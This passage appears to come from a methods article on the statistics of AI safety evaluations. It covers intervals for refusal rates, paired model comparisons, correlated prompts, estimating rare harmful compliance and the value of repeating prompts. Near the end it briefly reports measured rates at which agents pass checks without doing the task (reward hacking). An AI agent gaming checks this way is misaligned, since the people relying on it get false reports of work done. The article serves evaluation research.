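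The next table adds the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. This interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary.

| Method | 2 refusals in 50 | No refusals in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | −1.4% to 9.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Beta | 1.2% to 13.5% | 0.05% to 7.0% |
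| Clopper–Pearson | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 7.1% |

The choice of interval hardly matters when there are more answers and the rate is less extreme. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with a rate of 88%, apparently from about 300 texts. The simple interval is 84.3% to 91.7%, and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%.

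### The argument over the central limit theorem

The simple interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended standard errors of this kind for tests of language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argued in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that these standard errors are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

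Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, using true success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the observed answers, also gave intervals that were too narrow. The Wilson and beta intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every sample size.

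Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, repeated the exercise with twelve true rates between 2% and 98%, most of them far from 50%. Arawjo also drew small random samples from the results of real benchmarks and treated the rate in the full results as the true rate. The next table shows how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

| Answers | Simple, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Simple, real results | Wilson, real results |
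|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 96% | 85% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The simple interval did much better on the real results, probably because fewer of those rates were extreme. For refusals, the simulated columns may be the better guide, since developers aim for rates close to 100% on harmful prompts and 0% on safe ones. When gpt-4o-mini refused 98 of 100 harmful prompts, the simple interval was 95.3% to 100.7%, and the Wilson interval was 93.0% to 99.4%.

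The two sides disagree less than the title of the 2025 paper suggests. Miller recommends the theorem for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately name no sample size above which it is safe, because that depends on the circumstances. Nobody in the debate favours the bootstrap for a plain average. Miller considers it unnecessary, and Arawjo strongly advises against it below 100 answers. The Wilson interval takes one line of code and also works for large samples, so there is little reason to use the simple interval for a single rate.

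### Comparing two models

The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is

√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B)

With equal samples and similar rates, the standard error of the difference between two rates is about 1.4 times the standard error of either rate. Checking whether two models' intervals overlap, a common way to compare them, is therefore too strict a test. If model A refuses 50% of 400 prompts and model B refuses 58% of another 400, the intervals run from 45.1% to 54.9% and from 53.2% to 62.8%. They overlap, but the 8-point difference exceeds its margin of error of 6.9 points, so it is hard to explain by chance alone.

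An evaluator can calculate the sample size before starting. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models are equal, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. The difference must then be 2.8 standard errors. It takes 1.96 to reach significance, and a further 0.84 so that chance pulls the result back below that line in only 20% of tests. Squaring 2.8 gives about 7.85, so for a difference of δ each model needs

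n = 7.85 × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B))/δ²

| Rates to tell apart | Answers per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 |

Detecting a gap of five percentage points takes fewer answers when the rates are low than when they are near 50%. But gaps between low rates are usually smaller, and detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes six times as many answers as detecting a rise from 50% to 60%.

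A small test can easily miss a real difference. With 100 answers per model, the chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 60% is only about 30%. Finding no significant difference in such a test is therefore weak evidence that the models are equal.

### Giving both models the same prompts

These sample sizes assume that each model gets its own prompts. Giving both models the same prompts usually makes the comparison more precise, because some prompts draw refusals from almost any model and others from almost none. A set that happens to contain many alarming prompts raises both refusal rates, and much of the effect disappears when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. In terms of variances,

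Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to refuse the same prompts.

Suppose two models, A and B, each answer the same 200 prompts. Both refuse 18, only A refuses 12, only B refuses 2, and neither refuses the other 168. A's refusal rate is 15% and B's is 10%. If we ignore the pairing, the difference is 5 points with a margin of error of 6.5 points, which is compatible with no difference. The paired calculation uses the variance of the 200 per-prompt differences, and the margin falls to 3.6 points.

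McNemar's test uses only the 14 prompts on which the models disagree. If the models were equally likely to refuse, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur 1.3% of the time. The mid-p version of the test counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, which gives 0.7%. Arawjo recommends mid-p for small paired tests with yes-or-no labels. For the interval for the difference in refusal rates, Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary prompt to each of the two counts of disagreement and here gives 1.1 to 8.8 points. Bowyer and colleagues had proposed a Bayesian method for the same purpose, but in Arawjo's simulations the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage, gave fewer false alarms and ran much faster.

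How much pairing helps depends on how similarly the models behave. Wang (2025) measured this for more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. As an example, the next table gives the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant between two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The second column is for an evaluator who averages many answers to each problem, which removes most of the random variation between repeats.

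| | One answer per problem | Many answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

These figures are the smallest observed differences that count as significant, so a true difference of 11 points would reach significance only about half the time in the unpaired test. An 80% chance of reaching it needs a true difference of about 15 points. Wang notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gives unpaired intervals of around ±7 points on this benchmark. By that method, two models have to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be significant, and many of the differences in the report are smaller.

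Across most of the tests, Wang found that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 times as large, so pairing roughly halves the number of prompts required. A simple statistical model explains this. Suppose two models have the same probability u of solving a given problem but draw their answers independently. The variance of the difference on that problem is 2u(1 − u). If u varies between problems according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which most problems are either very easy or very hard, the average of 2u(1 − u) is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single model's score.

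All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so we don't know whether the rule holds for refusals. Models from two companies may follow different policies on, say, medical advice, which would make pairing less helpful. Pairing would help more with two versions of the same model, since they probably agree more often. A paired analysis also requires both models' labels for every prompt, so a reader who has only two published rates can't do one.

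In a widely quoted calculation, Miller finds that a paired test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three points with 80% power, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. The calculation assumes that a model's answer to a given question does not vary randomly, as when the evaluator can read off the exact probability of the right answer. If the evaluator instead samples one answer per question, and the answers vary as much as in another of Miller's examples, the same formula gives about 3,900.

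### Prompts that resemble each other

Every calculation so far treats the prompts as independent. But test authors often write several prompts on one topic or translate each prompt into several languages, and a model that refuses one prompt in such a group will probably refuse the others. Miller recalculated the standard errors for three tests to allow for these groups. The standard error almost doubled for MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in ten languages, and tripled for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text.

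If each source contributes m prompts, and the correlation between the results for two prompts from the same source is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is the factor by which correlation between answers increases the variance of a rate. Qiu (2026) tested it in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using school maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. With 10 templates, the correlation within templates was about 0.74, so the design effect was 7.7 and the 100 problems carried about as much information as 13 independent ones. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed the same width but contained the true score only 51% of the time.

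The effect can be much weaker. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation between tasks from the same project was about 0.04. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. Qiu also found that the results of 10 earlier systems were enough to predict this loss of precision for a typical new system. An evaluator with old results for a set of refusal prompts could plan a new test the same way.

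Anthropic's test of political even-handedness has nine pairs of prompts per topic. If the correlation within topics were 0.2, the design effect would be 2.6, and the 1,350 pairs would be about as informative as 520 independent ones. Repeated trials with one prompt also give less information than the same number of independent trials. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play games, reports that its intervals became about four times as wide after allowing for trials that shared a prompt and a game.

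Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe a more general approach in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST. They recommend fitting an explicit statistical model to the results, which can estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation.

### Behaviour too rare to observe

Some of the behaviours developers worry about most may never occur in a test. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is at least 5% for values of p up to about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if none of 1,000 answers is harmful, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%.

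The upper end of a two-sided interval is slightly higher, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a comparison of Claude, Gemini and GPT in one scenario, used 30 answers per condition. Some behaviours it looked for never appeared in some conditions, but the Wilson interval for their rates there still reaches 11.4%. Anthropic published an over-refusal rate of 0% for Fable 5.1. If that figure came from 1,000 independent answers, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, and if it came from 10,000, as high as 0.03%.

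Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million answers without a single event. That would be a large test, but a popular product produces far more answers. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 answers would probably not appear in a test of 10,000, but would occur about 10,000 times in a billion answers. Estimating such a rate to within 20% takes even more data than detecting it, because an evaluator needs about 100 events, which would mean ten million answers.

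As with other rare categories, labels provide little information about insults because nearly every answer gets the same label. Graded scores can show that one model often comes close to an insult while another never does, even if neither insults anyone in 1,000 answers. But a bell curve fitted to the scores can give a badly wrong estimate of how often extreme scores occur.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a score to estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. One of their examples is extremely long answers, which waste computing power. They begin with random prompts and keep a fixed share, say the tenth that produced the longest answers. They then vary those prompts slightly and discard any variation whose answer is shorter than the shortest one they kept. The shortest answer in the longest tenth of the new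 batch becomes the next minimum, and the process repeats. If two such rounds are followed by a batch in which 25 of 100 answers pass the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.25%. This takes roughly 300 answers, whereas 300 answers to random prompts would include fewer than one such event on average.

Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates with as few as 200 answers. But they generated their prompts with a mathematical procedure, and different procedures gave very different probabilities. They describe the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of what happens in real use. The method also needs a score for each answer, because yes-or-no labels don't show which answers came closest to the behaviour being measured.

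Another option is importance sampling, in which the evaluator draws answers from an altered distribution where harmful ones are more common, then weights each harmful answer to correct for the change. If the original model was a thousand times less likely to produce an answer than the altered distribution was, that answer counts as a thousandth. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that for most of the harmful requests they tested, 1,000 weighted answers gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

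Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request when compliance is rare. They blend the model with a less safe variant in different proportions and measure each blend's compliance rate. Compliance is common when the variant dominates and becomes rarer as the original model's share grows. They found that the logarithm of the rate falls roughly in a straight line once the rate is below 50%, so they extend the line to estimate the original model's rate. If equal steps towards the original gave rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the estimate for the next step would be 0.01%. Each answer still gets only a yes-or-no label, and the continuous information comes from how the rate changes across the blends.

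They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using requests it had not complied with in 100 attempts. The method had to identify which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. It did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. The factor of 30 therefore describes how well the method ranks requests by risk, and the estimated rates may not be as precise as those from 30 times as many answers.

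Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the method needs another model in which the behaviour is more common, and that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere. If the line bends where there is no data, the estimate could be wrong by a large factor, and more answers from the other blends might not reveal the error. The judge's false alarms also matter at such low rates. If the true rate is one in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, false alarms would outnumber real cases by about ten to one.

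## What is gained by asking the same prompt several times?

An evaluator who has run out of prompts can repeat the old ones without having to write or check anything new. Repeats show how consistently a model behaves, but they usually improve the precision of a category rate less than the same number of answers to new prompts would.

### Variance between and within prompts

Suppose an evaluator draws N prompts at random and collects K answers to each. For one prompt x, the share of refusals among the K answers varies around the true probability θ(x), with a variance of θ(x)(1 − θ(x))/K. The average of θ(x)(1 − θ(x)) over all prompts is the within-prompt variance. The probabilities themselves also differ from prompt to prompt, and their variance is the between-prompt variance. The two kinds of chance error are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The category rate is an average over N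 independent prompts, which gives it a variance of

(between + within/K)/N

Miller recommended this way of splitting the variance for tests of language models in 2024. The formula multiplies out to between/N + within/(N × K). The first term depends only on the number of prompts, N, and the second only on the total number of answers, N × K. So if new prompts take no effort to obtain, it is best to ask each one once.

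In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the between-prompt variance is 1/12 and the within-prompt variance is 1/6. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers cut the variance of the rate by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the between-prompt variance remains. Doubling the number of prompts instead would cut it by half, and quadrupling them would cut it by three quarters.

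Refusal probabilities are rarely spread so evenly, since most models refuse most harmful prompts nearly every time. Suppose a model refuses 90% of prompts with a probability of 0.99 and the other 10% with a probability of 0.5. Its refusal rate is 94.1%, and the two variances are

between = 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.99 − 0.5)² = 0.0216

within = 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0339

If the evaluator can collect 500 answers, asking 100 prompts five times each gives a standard error of 1.7 points, while asking 500 prompts once each gives 1.05. The 500 answers to 100 prompts give about the same precision as one answer to each of 196 different prompts.

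An evaluator who puts all 500 answers into the simple formula for a proportion gets a standard error of 1.05 points in both cases, which is much too small when the answers come from only 100 prompts. The correct method is to calculate a refusal rate for each prompt and treat those 100 rates as the data. Their variance divided by 100 already includes both sources of error.

Two answers per prompt are enough to estimate the two variances separately. Two answers to a prompt get different labels with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so the within-prompt variance is half the share of prompts with mismatched labels. In the refusal example, about 6.8% of prompts would have a mismatch, which gives a within-prompt variance of 0.034. Subtracting this from p(1 − p), which is 0.0555 for a rate of 94.1%, leaves 0.0216 for the between-prompt variance. A pilot with 100 prompts would contain only about seven mismatches,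 so the estimate would be rough.

Repeats are more useful when two models answer the same prompts, because pairing removes some of the between-prompt variance. Miller gives an example with 198 prompts and two models whose probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. The smallest difference that the test can detect with 80% power is 13.2 points with one answer per prompt and 7.5 points with ten. It would be 4.2 points if the evaluator could spread the same 1,980 answers per model over 1,980 prompts.

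### Which rate does the evaluator want?

These calculations treat the 100 prompts as a sample from a much larger collection of similar prompts. If an evaluator cares only about the rate on these 100 prompts, for example, to check whether a new version of a model has changed on a standard benchmark, the choice of prompts causes no error and the variance is within/(N × K). In the refusal example, asking each prompt five times instead of once then cuts the standard error from 1.8 points to 0.8.

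An evaluator might want to know how the model treats each prompt, for instance to find requests that need more safety training. Without further assumptions, the only way to learn more about a particular prompt is to ask it again.

The next table gives the standard errors for all three targets in the refusal example, in percentage points. The last column is for a single prompt that the model refuses half the time.

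| Answers per prompt | Rate over all such prompts | Rate on these 100 prompts | Refusal probability of one borderline prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 50 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 35 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 22 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 16 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 7 |

With 50 answers per prompt, the evaluator would know the rate on the 100 prompts almost exactly, but would know little more about prompts in general than with ten answers per prompt. The estimate for a single borderline prompt would still have a 95% interval of about plus or minus 14 points.

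An evaluator may also run only some of the prompts in a fixed benchmark. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that, in comparisons between judges, the between-prompt part of the variance is then multiplied by 1 − N/N₀, where N is the number of prompts asked and N₀ is the number in the benchmark. The same reasoning applies to refusals. In our example, with a benchmark of 500 prompts and a budget of 500 answers, asking 100 of the prompts five times each gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 0.8 for asking all 500 once.

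It isn't always clear whether a published margin of error applies only to a benchmark's own tasks or to tasks in general. Messing points out that several benchmarks report only the variation between repeated runs, which is too little to support claims about tasks in general. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well models work in a computer's command line, has 89 tasks, and the intervals on its leaderboard cover only reruns of those tasks. For 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, these intervals don't overlap. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to its tools, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Some of the differences may still be real, since requiring intervals not to overlap is a strict test.

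### When a new prompt costs more than a repeat

New prompts are often expensive, because an expert may have to write each one and check that it really belongs in the test. Suppose a new prompt costs c times as much as an answer, including the cost of labelling the answer. With a budget worth C answers, the evaluator can afford N = C/(c + K) prompts. The variance of the rate is then

(between + within/K) × (c + K)/C

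Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, of which only between × K and within × c/K depend on K. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of answers per prompt is

K = √(c × within/between)

In the refusal example, the ratio of within-prompt to between-prompt variance is 1.57. If a prompt costs as much as ten answers, the best number of answers per prompt (K) is about 4. A budget worth 1,400 answers would pay for 100 prompts with four answers each, giving a standard error of 1.7 points. The same money would pay for 127 prompts with one answer each, for a standard error of 2.1 points, or 70 prompts with ten answers each, for 1.9 points.

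*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies this formula to tests of programming ability. The within-problem variance was only 0.28 times the between-problem variance, so the best K was 0.53 × √c. Because K must be a whole number, a second answer is worthwhile only when a problem costs more than about seven answers. Five answers are best when it costs about as much as 88. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the intervals by only about 12%.

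The evaluator doesn't need to know the costs precisely. If problems cost ten times as much as assumed, using five answers instead of the ideal 16 makes the interval only 1.3% wider. If they cost a tenth as much, using five makes it 9% wider than it could have been. A small pilot can also estimate the variances reasonably well. Two or three runs on half the problems were enough to estimate the between-problem share of the variance with an average error of about 0.1.

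### Planning where the answers go

Messing used MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, to test how much a poor plan increases error. One plan was to ask every question three times. The other was to use estimates of the variances to choose between new questions, new wordings of the instructions and repeats. At every budget, the first plan had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the second.

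This is about what the formula predicts. Asking each question three times leaves room for a third as many questions, so if the repeats added nothing, the error would be √3, or 1.7, times as large. About 80% of the variance in Messing's data came from differences between questions, so the planned allocation used all 200 questions before adding new wordings. The result could be different for refusals, because within-prompt variance may be a larger share of the total.

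Messing's study of safety labels also included repeats, but these were repeated calls to the judges about the same answers. Variation among repeats contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the safety rate. Messing projects that keeping the same three judges but going from three wordings of the prompt to five, with eight repeats of each, would cut the standard error by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of a single call per answer.

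If the target is the rate on a fixed set of prompts, an evaluator can estimate it more precisely by repeating some prompts more than others. A prompt that the model refuses half the time needs many more answers than one it always refuses. Under the best plan, called Neyman allocation, the number of answers to each prompt is proportional to √(θ(1 − θ)), where θ is the probability that an answer falls in the category being measured. In the refusal example, each borderline prompt would get about 18 of the 500 answers and each clear one between three and four, which would reduce the standard error from 0.8 points to 0.6.

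The evaluator must then average the refusal rates of the individual prompts instead of pooling all the answers. Pooling would give a refusal rate of about 81%, although the true rate on the set is 94%, because the ten borderline prompts would supply more than a third of the answers.

Nobody knows the probabilities beforehand, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, first ask every question equally often, estimate the probabilities from the results, and use the estimates to distribute the remaining answers. Across 107 combinations of a model and a benchmark, mostly in mathematics, science and programming, this method lowered the variance by an average of 12.8% compared with equal repeats at a budget of 8 answers per question, and by 33.6% at 64. Using the true probabilities would have lowered it by about 60%. At 8 answers per question, a few more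 equal repeats reached the same precision sooner, because the method has to wait for the results of its first stage.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) applies the same idea to judges that give the same answer different scores on repeated calls. Its method uses more calls on the answers whose scores vary most. On two collections of rated answers, the largest error in any answer's estimated score was smaller with this method than with calls divided equally.

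It isn't clear that adaptive methods help with refusals. Longjohn and colleagues tried choosing each next prompt by how much another answer to it was likely to reduce the remaining uncertainty. In one test, a judge compared two models' answers to 80 prompts, and the aim was to count the prompts on which the first model would win more than 75% of the time. The estimate was fairly stable after an average of 35 answers per prompt. When they went through the prompts in turn instead, the estimate had not settled after 50.

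In their refusal test, they wanted to count the harmful prompts that the model would refuse more than 95% of the time, and the adaptive methods had no clear advantage. The model refused nearly all the prompts nearly every time, and it takes many answers to confirm that a probability is above 95%. Almost every prompt therefore needed many answers, so the adaptive methods could save few. An evaluator who wanted the average refusal rate instead might still benefit from these methods, because prompts that the model always refuses add almost nothing to the error of the average.

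Repeats can also show how precise an estimate is. Suppose an evaluator asks each prompt in a fixed set once. If the model always treats a given prompt the same way, the resulting rate is exactly right, but the evaluator can't know this without repeats. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, study this problem using 880 programming tasks with five recorded results each. They draw one result for every task and a second for 220 randomly chosen tasks, 1,100 in all, then use the number of mismatches among the 220 pairs to calculate an interval for the estimate.

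For 15 of 16 model configurations, these intervals were narrower than those from 1,100 results drawn at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Intervals based on the same results without the mismatches were typically more than twice as wide. The method did much worse on longer tasks. With agents that had up to two attempts at a task, its intervals were narrower than those from random sampling in only 6 of 144 comparisons. A refusal test with one short answer per prompt is more like the programming tasks than these longer ones.

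### Switching off the randomness

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the within-prompt variance, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, if the model always gives the likelier of two one-word answers once the randomness is off, every probability becomes 0 or 1. The within-prompt variance disappears, but the between-prompt variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for one answer per prompt with the randomness on, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

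Turning the randomness off can also change the rate itself. If the prompts' probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the rate averages 67% with the randomness on. With it off, the measured rate is 75%, because three quarters of the prompts have a probability above one half.

When a single word determines the answer, Miller recommends reading that word's probability directly from the model, which has the same effect as unlimited repeats. This works for multiple-choice questions but is less reliable for refusals, because an answer that begins with an apology may still help.

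With the randomness off, gpt-4o-mini refused 98 prompts, but Longjohn and colleagues estimated that 94 had a refusal probability above 95%. A test at zero temperature can hide this kind of difference, although part of the gap comes from the limits of 50 answers per prompt. The researchers start by assuming that refusal probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1, then update that assumption for each prompt. If the model refuses a prompt 10 times out of 10, they calculate a 69% chance that its refusal probability is above 95%. The chance is 98% for 50 refusals out of 50 and 84% for 49 out of 50.

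The estimated number of prompts above the line is the sum of these chances. If the model had always refused 98 prompts and never refused the other two, the estimate would have been about 96. So perhaps two of the four missing prompts reflect caution in the estimate, and the other two are evidence that the model sometimes complied with requests it had refused in the fixed test.

Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. In Larsen's five runs at this setting, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text every time for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. The answers probably vary because processing requests in batches slightly alters the calculations.

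### How often does the label of a prompt change?

In a study of individual prompts (revised October 2026), Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each temperature. A seed is a number that fixes the random draws. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers (20 per prompt and model) as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The next table gives the share of prompts that received more than one label.

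| Model | All 20 answers | Five answers at temperature 0 | Five answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

These shares depend heavily on the number of answers per prompt, because each further answer is another chance for a different label. The imaginary model in the refusal example would show more than one label on 14% of prompts after five answers and on 26% after 20. Most of that 26% would be prompts it refuses 99% of the time. Shares from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same number of answers per prompt.

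Some of the changes were also between neighbouring categories. The average share over the four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals, and to 17.8% if they count as compliance. Errors by the judge account for some changes too. For the two models that a second judge also labelled, Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, and the share fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He notes that this may also have removed some real changes, since judges tend to disagree about borderline answers.

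Larsen then asked how many answers it takes to find a prompt's usual label, which he defined as the most common label among all 20 answers. He tested this only on Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B labelling the answers. One randomly chosen answer matched the usual label 92.5% of the time, the majority of three 95.1%, and the majority of ten 97.8%.

These figures are somewhat too high, because the sampled answers are also part of the standard. A sample of all 20 answers would agree with it 100% of the time by construction. The problem is worse in the analysis of single temperatures, where the standard is the majority of only five answers. One answer matched that standard 98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% at 1, but one answer from a model that chose between two labels by tossing a coin would still match it 69% of the time.

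Agreement rises slowly because the remaining prompts are the difficult ones. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, one answer has a 90% chance of giving the usual label, and the majority of three has a 97% chance. If the model refuses it 60% of the time, taking the majority of three raises the chance only from 60% to 65%. "Refusal" is also a questionable description of a prompt that the model answers 40% of the time. For such prompts, the refusal probability is more informative than the majority label.

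Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt, and ten or more for decisions about releasing a model. This is reasonable for labelling individual prompts, but estimating the refusal rate takes fewer. With one answer per prompt, about 66 of the 876 prompts would get a label that differs from the majority, but many of these errors would cancel out in the refusal rate. The average within-prompt variance can't be larger than the average share of answers outside the majority, which was 7.5%. The standard error of the refusal rate on this set of prompts, with one answer each, is therefore at most √(0.075/876), or 0.9 percentage points.

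The label changed between answers mainly for a few kinds of request. For more than half of the prompts, all 20 answers from Llama 3.1 8B got the same label. The majority label covered less than 80% of the answers for 89% of the 112 prompts that mentioned copyright-related words, but for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. An evaluator could collect many fewer answers by repeating mainly the copyright prompts.

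All four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larsen did not test larger models, which may be more or less consistent.

### Stress tests with identical prompts

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tests language models by sending them the same prompts many times at several temperatures. It adapts a method from electronics, where engineers run parts under heat or high voltage until some fail. The test used 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, with five for each of 18 kinds of risk. Broadwater first collected three answers per prompt from each of four models at a temperature of zero, as an ordinary benchmark might. The stress test then collected 100 answers per prompt at zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

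In the short test, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1, and several kinds of risk produced no failures at all. In the long test, every model failed sometimes, and failures appeared in many more kinds of risk. With three answers to each of five prompts, an evaluator has only 15 answers per kind of risk. If a model fails 2% of the time, there is about a 74% chance that all 15 will be safe, assuming every prompt is equally likely to cause a failure.

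Repetition is most useful for finding individual prompts that occasionally cause a failure. If a model fails on a prompt 10% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 27% with three answers, 88% with 20, and more than 99% with 50. In a preliminary experiment with one model, Broadwater found that estimated failure rates changed little after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt.

The share of prompts without any failure was lower in the long test for every model, but this was almost certain to happen because more answers give a model more chances to fail. It doesn't show that the short test underestimated the average failure rate. If the judge and the definition of failure stay the same, three answers per prompt give a less precise estimate of that rate than 100 answers, but are just as likely to overestimate it.

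The definition of failure greatly affected how the models compared. The next table gives the failure rates of two models at temperature zero, based on 9,000 answers from each.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and other non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| The same, plus gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

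GPT-OSS-20B produced gibberish about 6% of the time and Gemma almost never did, so counting gibberish as a safety failure narrows the gap between them considerably. Repeating the prompt cannot settle whether it should count. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.8 lowered GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate under the broadest definition from about 8% to about 3%, while the other three models' rates changed little.

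Broadwater multiplies the failure rates by the number of requests to predict how many failures a deployed model would produce. For Gemma, the two broader definitions of failure give about 19,500 failures per 100,000 requests. This prediction applies only to requests like the 90 in the test, which all concern safety or security risks, whereas most requests people make to a model are harmless.

The 9,000 answers also provide less information about other risky prompts than 9,000 independent answers would. If the answers were independent, the standard error of Gemma's 19.5% would be 0.4 points. If Gemma always treated a given prompt the same way, they would count as only 90 answers, and the standard error would be 4.2 points. The true standard error lies between these values and could be estimated from the failure rates of the individual prompts.

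## When are categories adequate, and how many are needed?

Many decisions depend on how often something happens. A company that lets an AI agent do its bookkeeping mainly wants to know how often the agent will cheat, not how one instance of cheating differs from another. The security startup Gray Swan measures how often agents pass a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. An agent with 100 opportunities to cheat each day would cheat about once a day at the lower rate and about four times a day at the higher one.

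Labels are also easy for people to check. A reader can decide whether an answer is a refusal, but can't confirm by reading two answers that the distance between their embeddings should be 0.21. Rates are convenient for comparing many models, because 20 models have 20 refusal rates but 190 pairwise distances.

### What to check first

These advantages matter little if the labels leave out what the evaluator needs to know. The most basic condition for categories to be adequate is that the decision depends on the category. For example, if a developer will hold back a release whenever the model refuses more than 5% of safe requests, the developer needs only the over-refusal rate, because further detail about the refusals would not change the decision.

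Answers in the same category must also be alike in the ways that matter to that decision. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method for making refusals more constructive, with explanations and safer alternatives, while the model keeps refusing the same requests. If the method works perfectly, the refusal rate doesn't change. The rate can therefore show whether the method has made the model refuse less often, but not whether the refusals have become more constructive.

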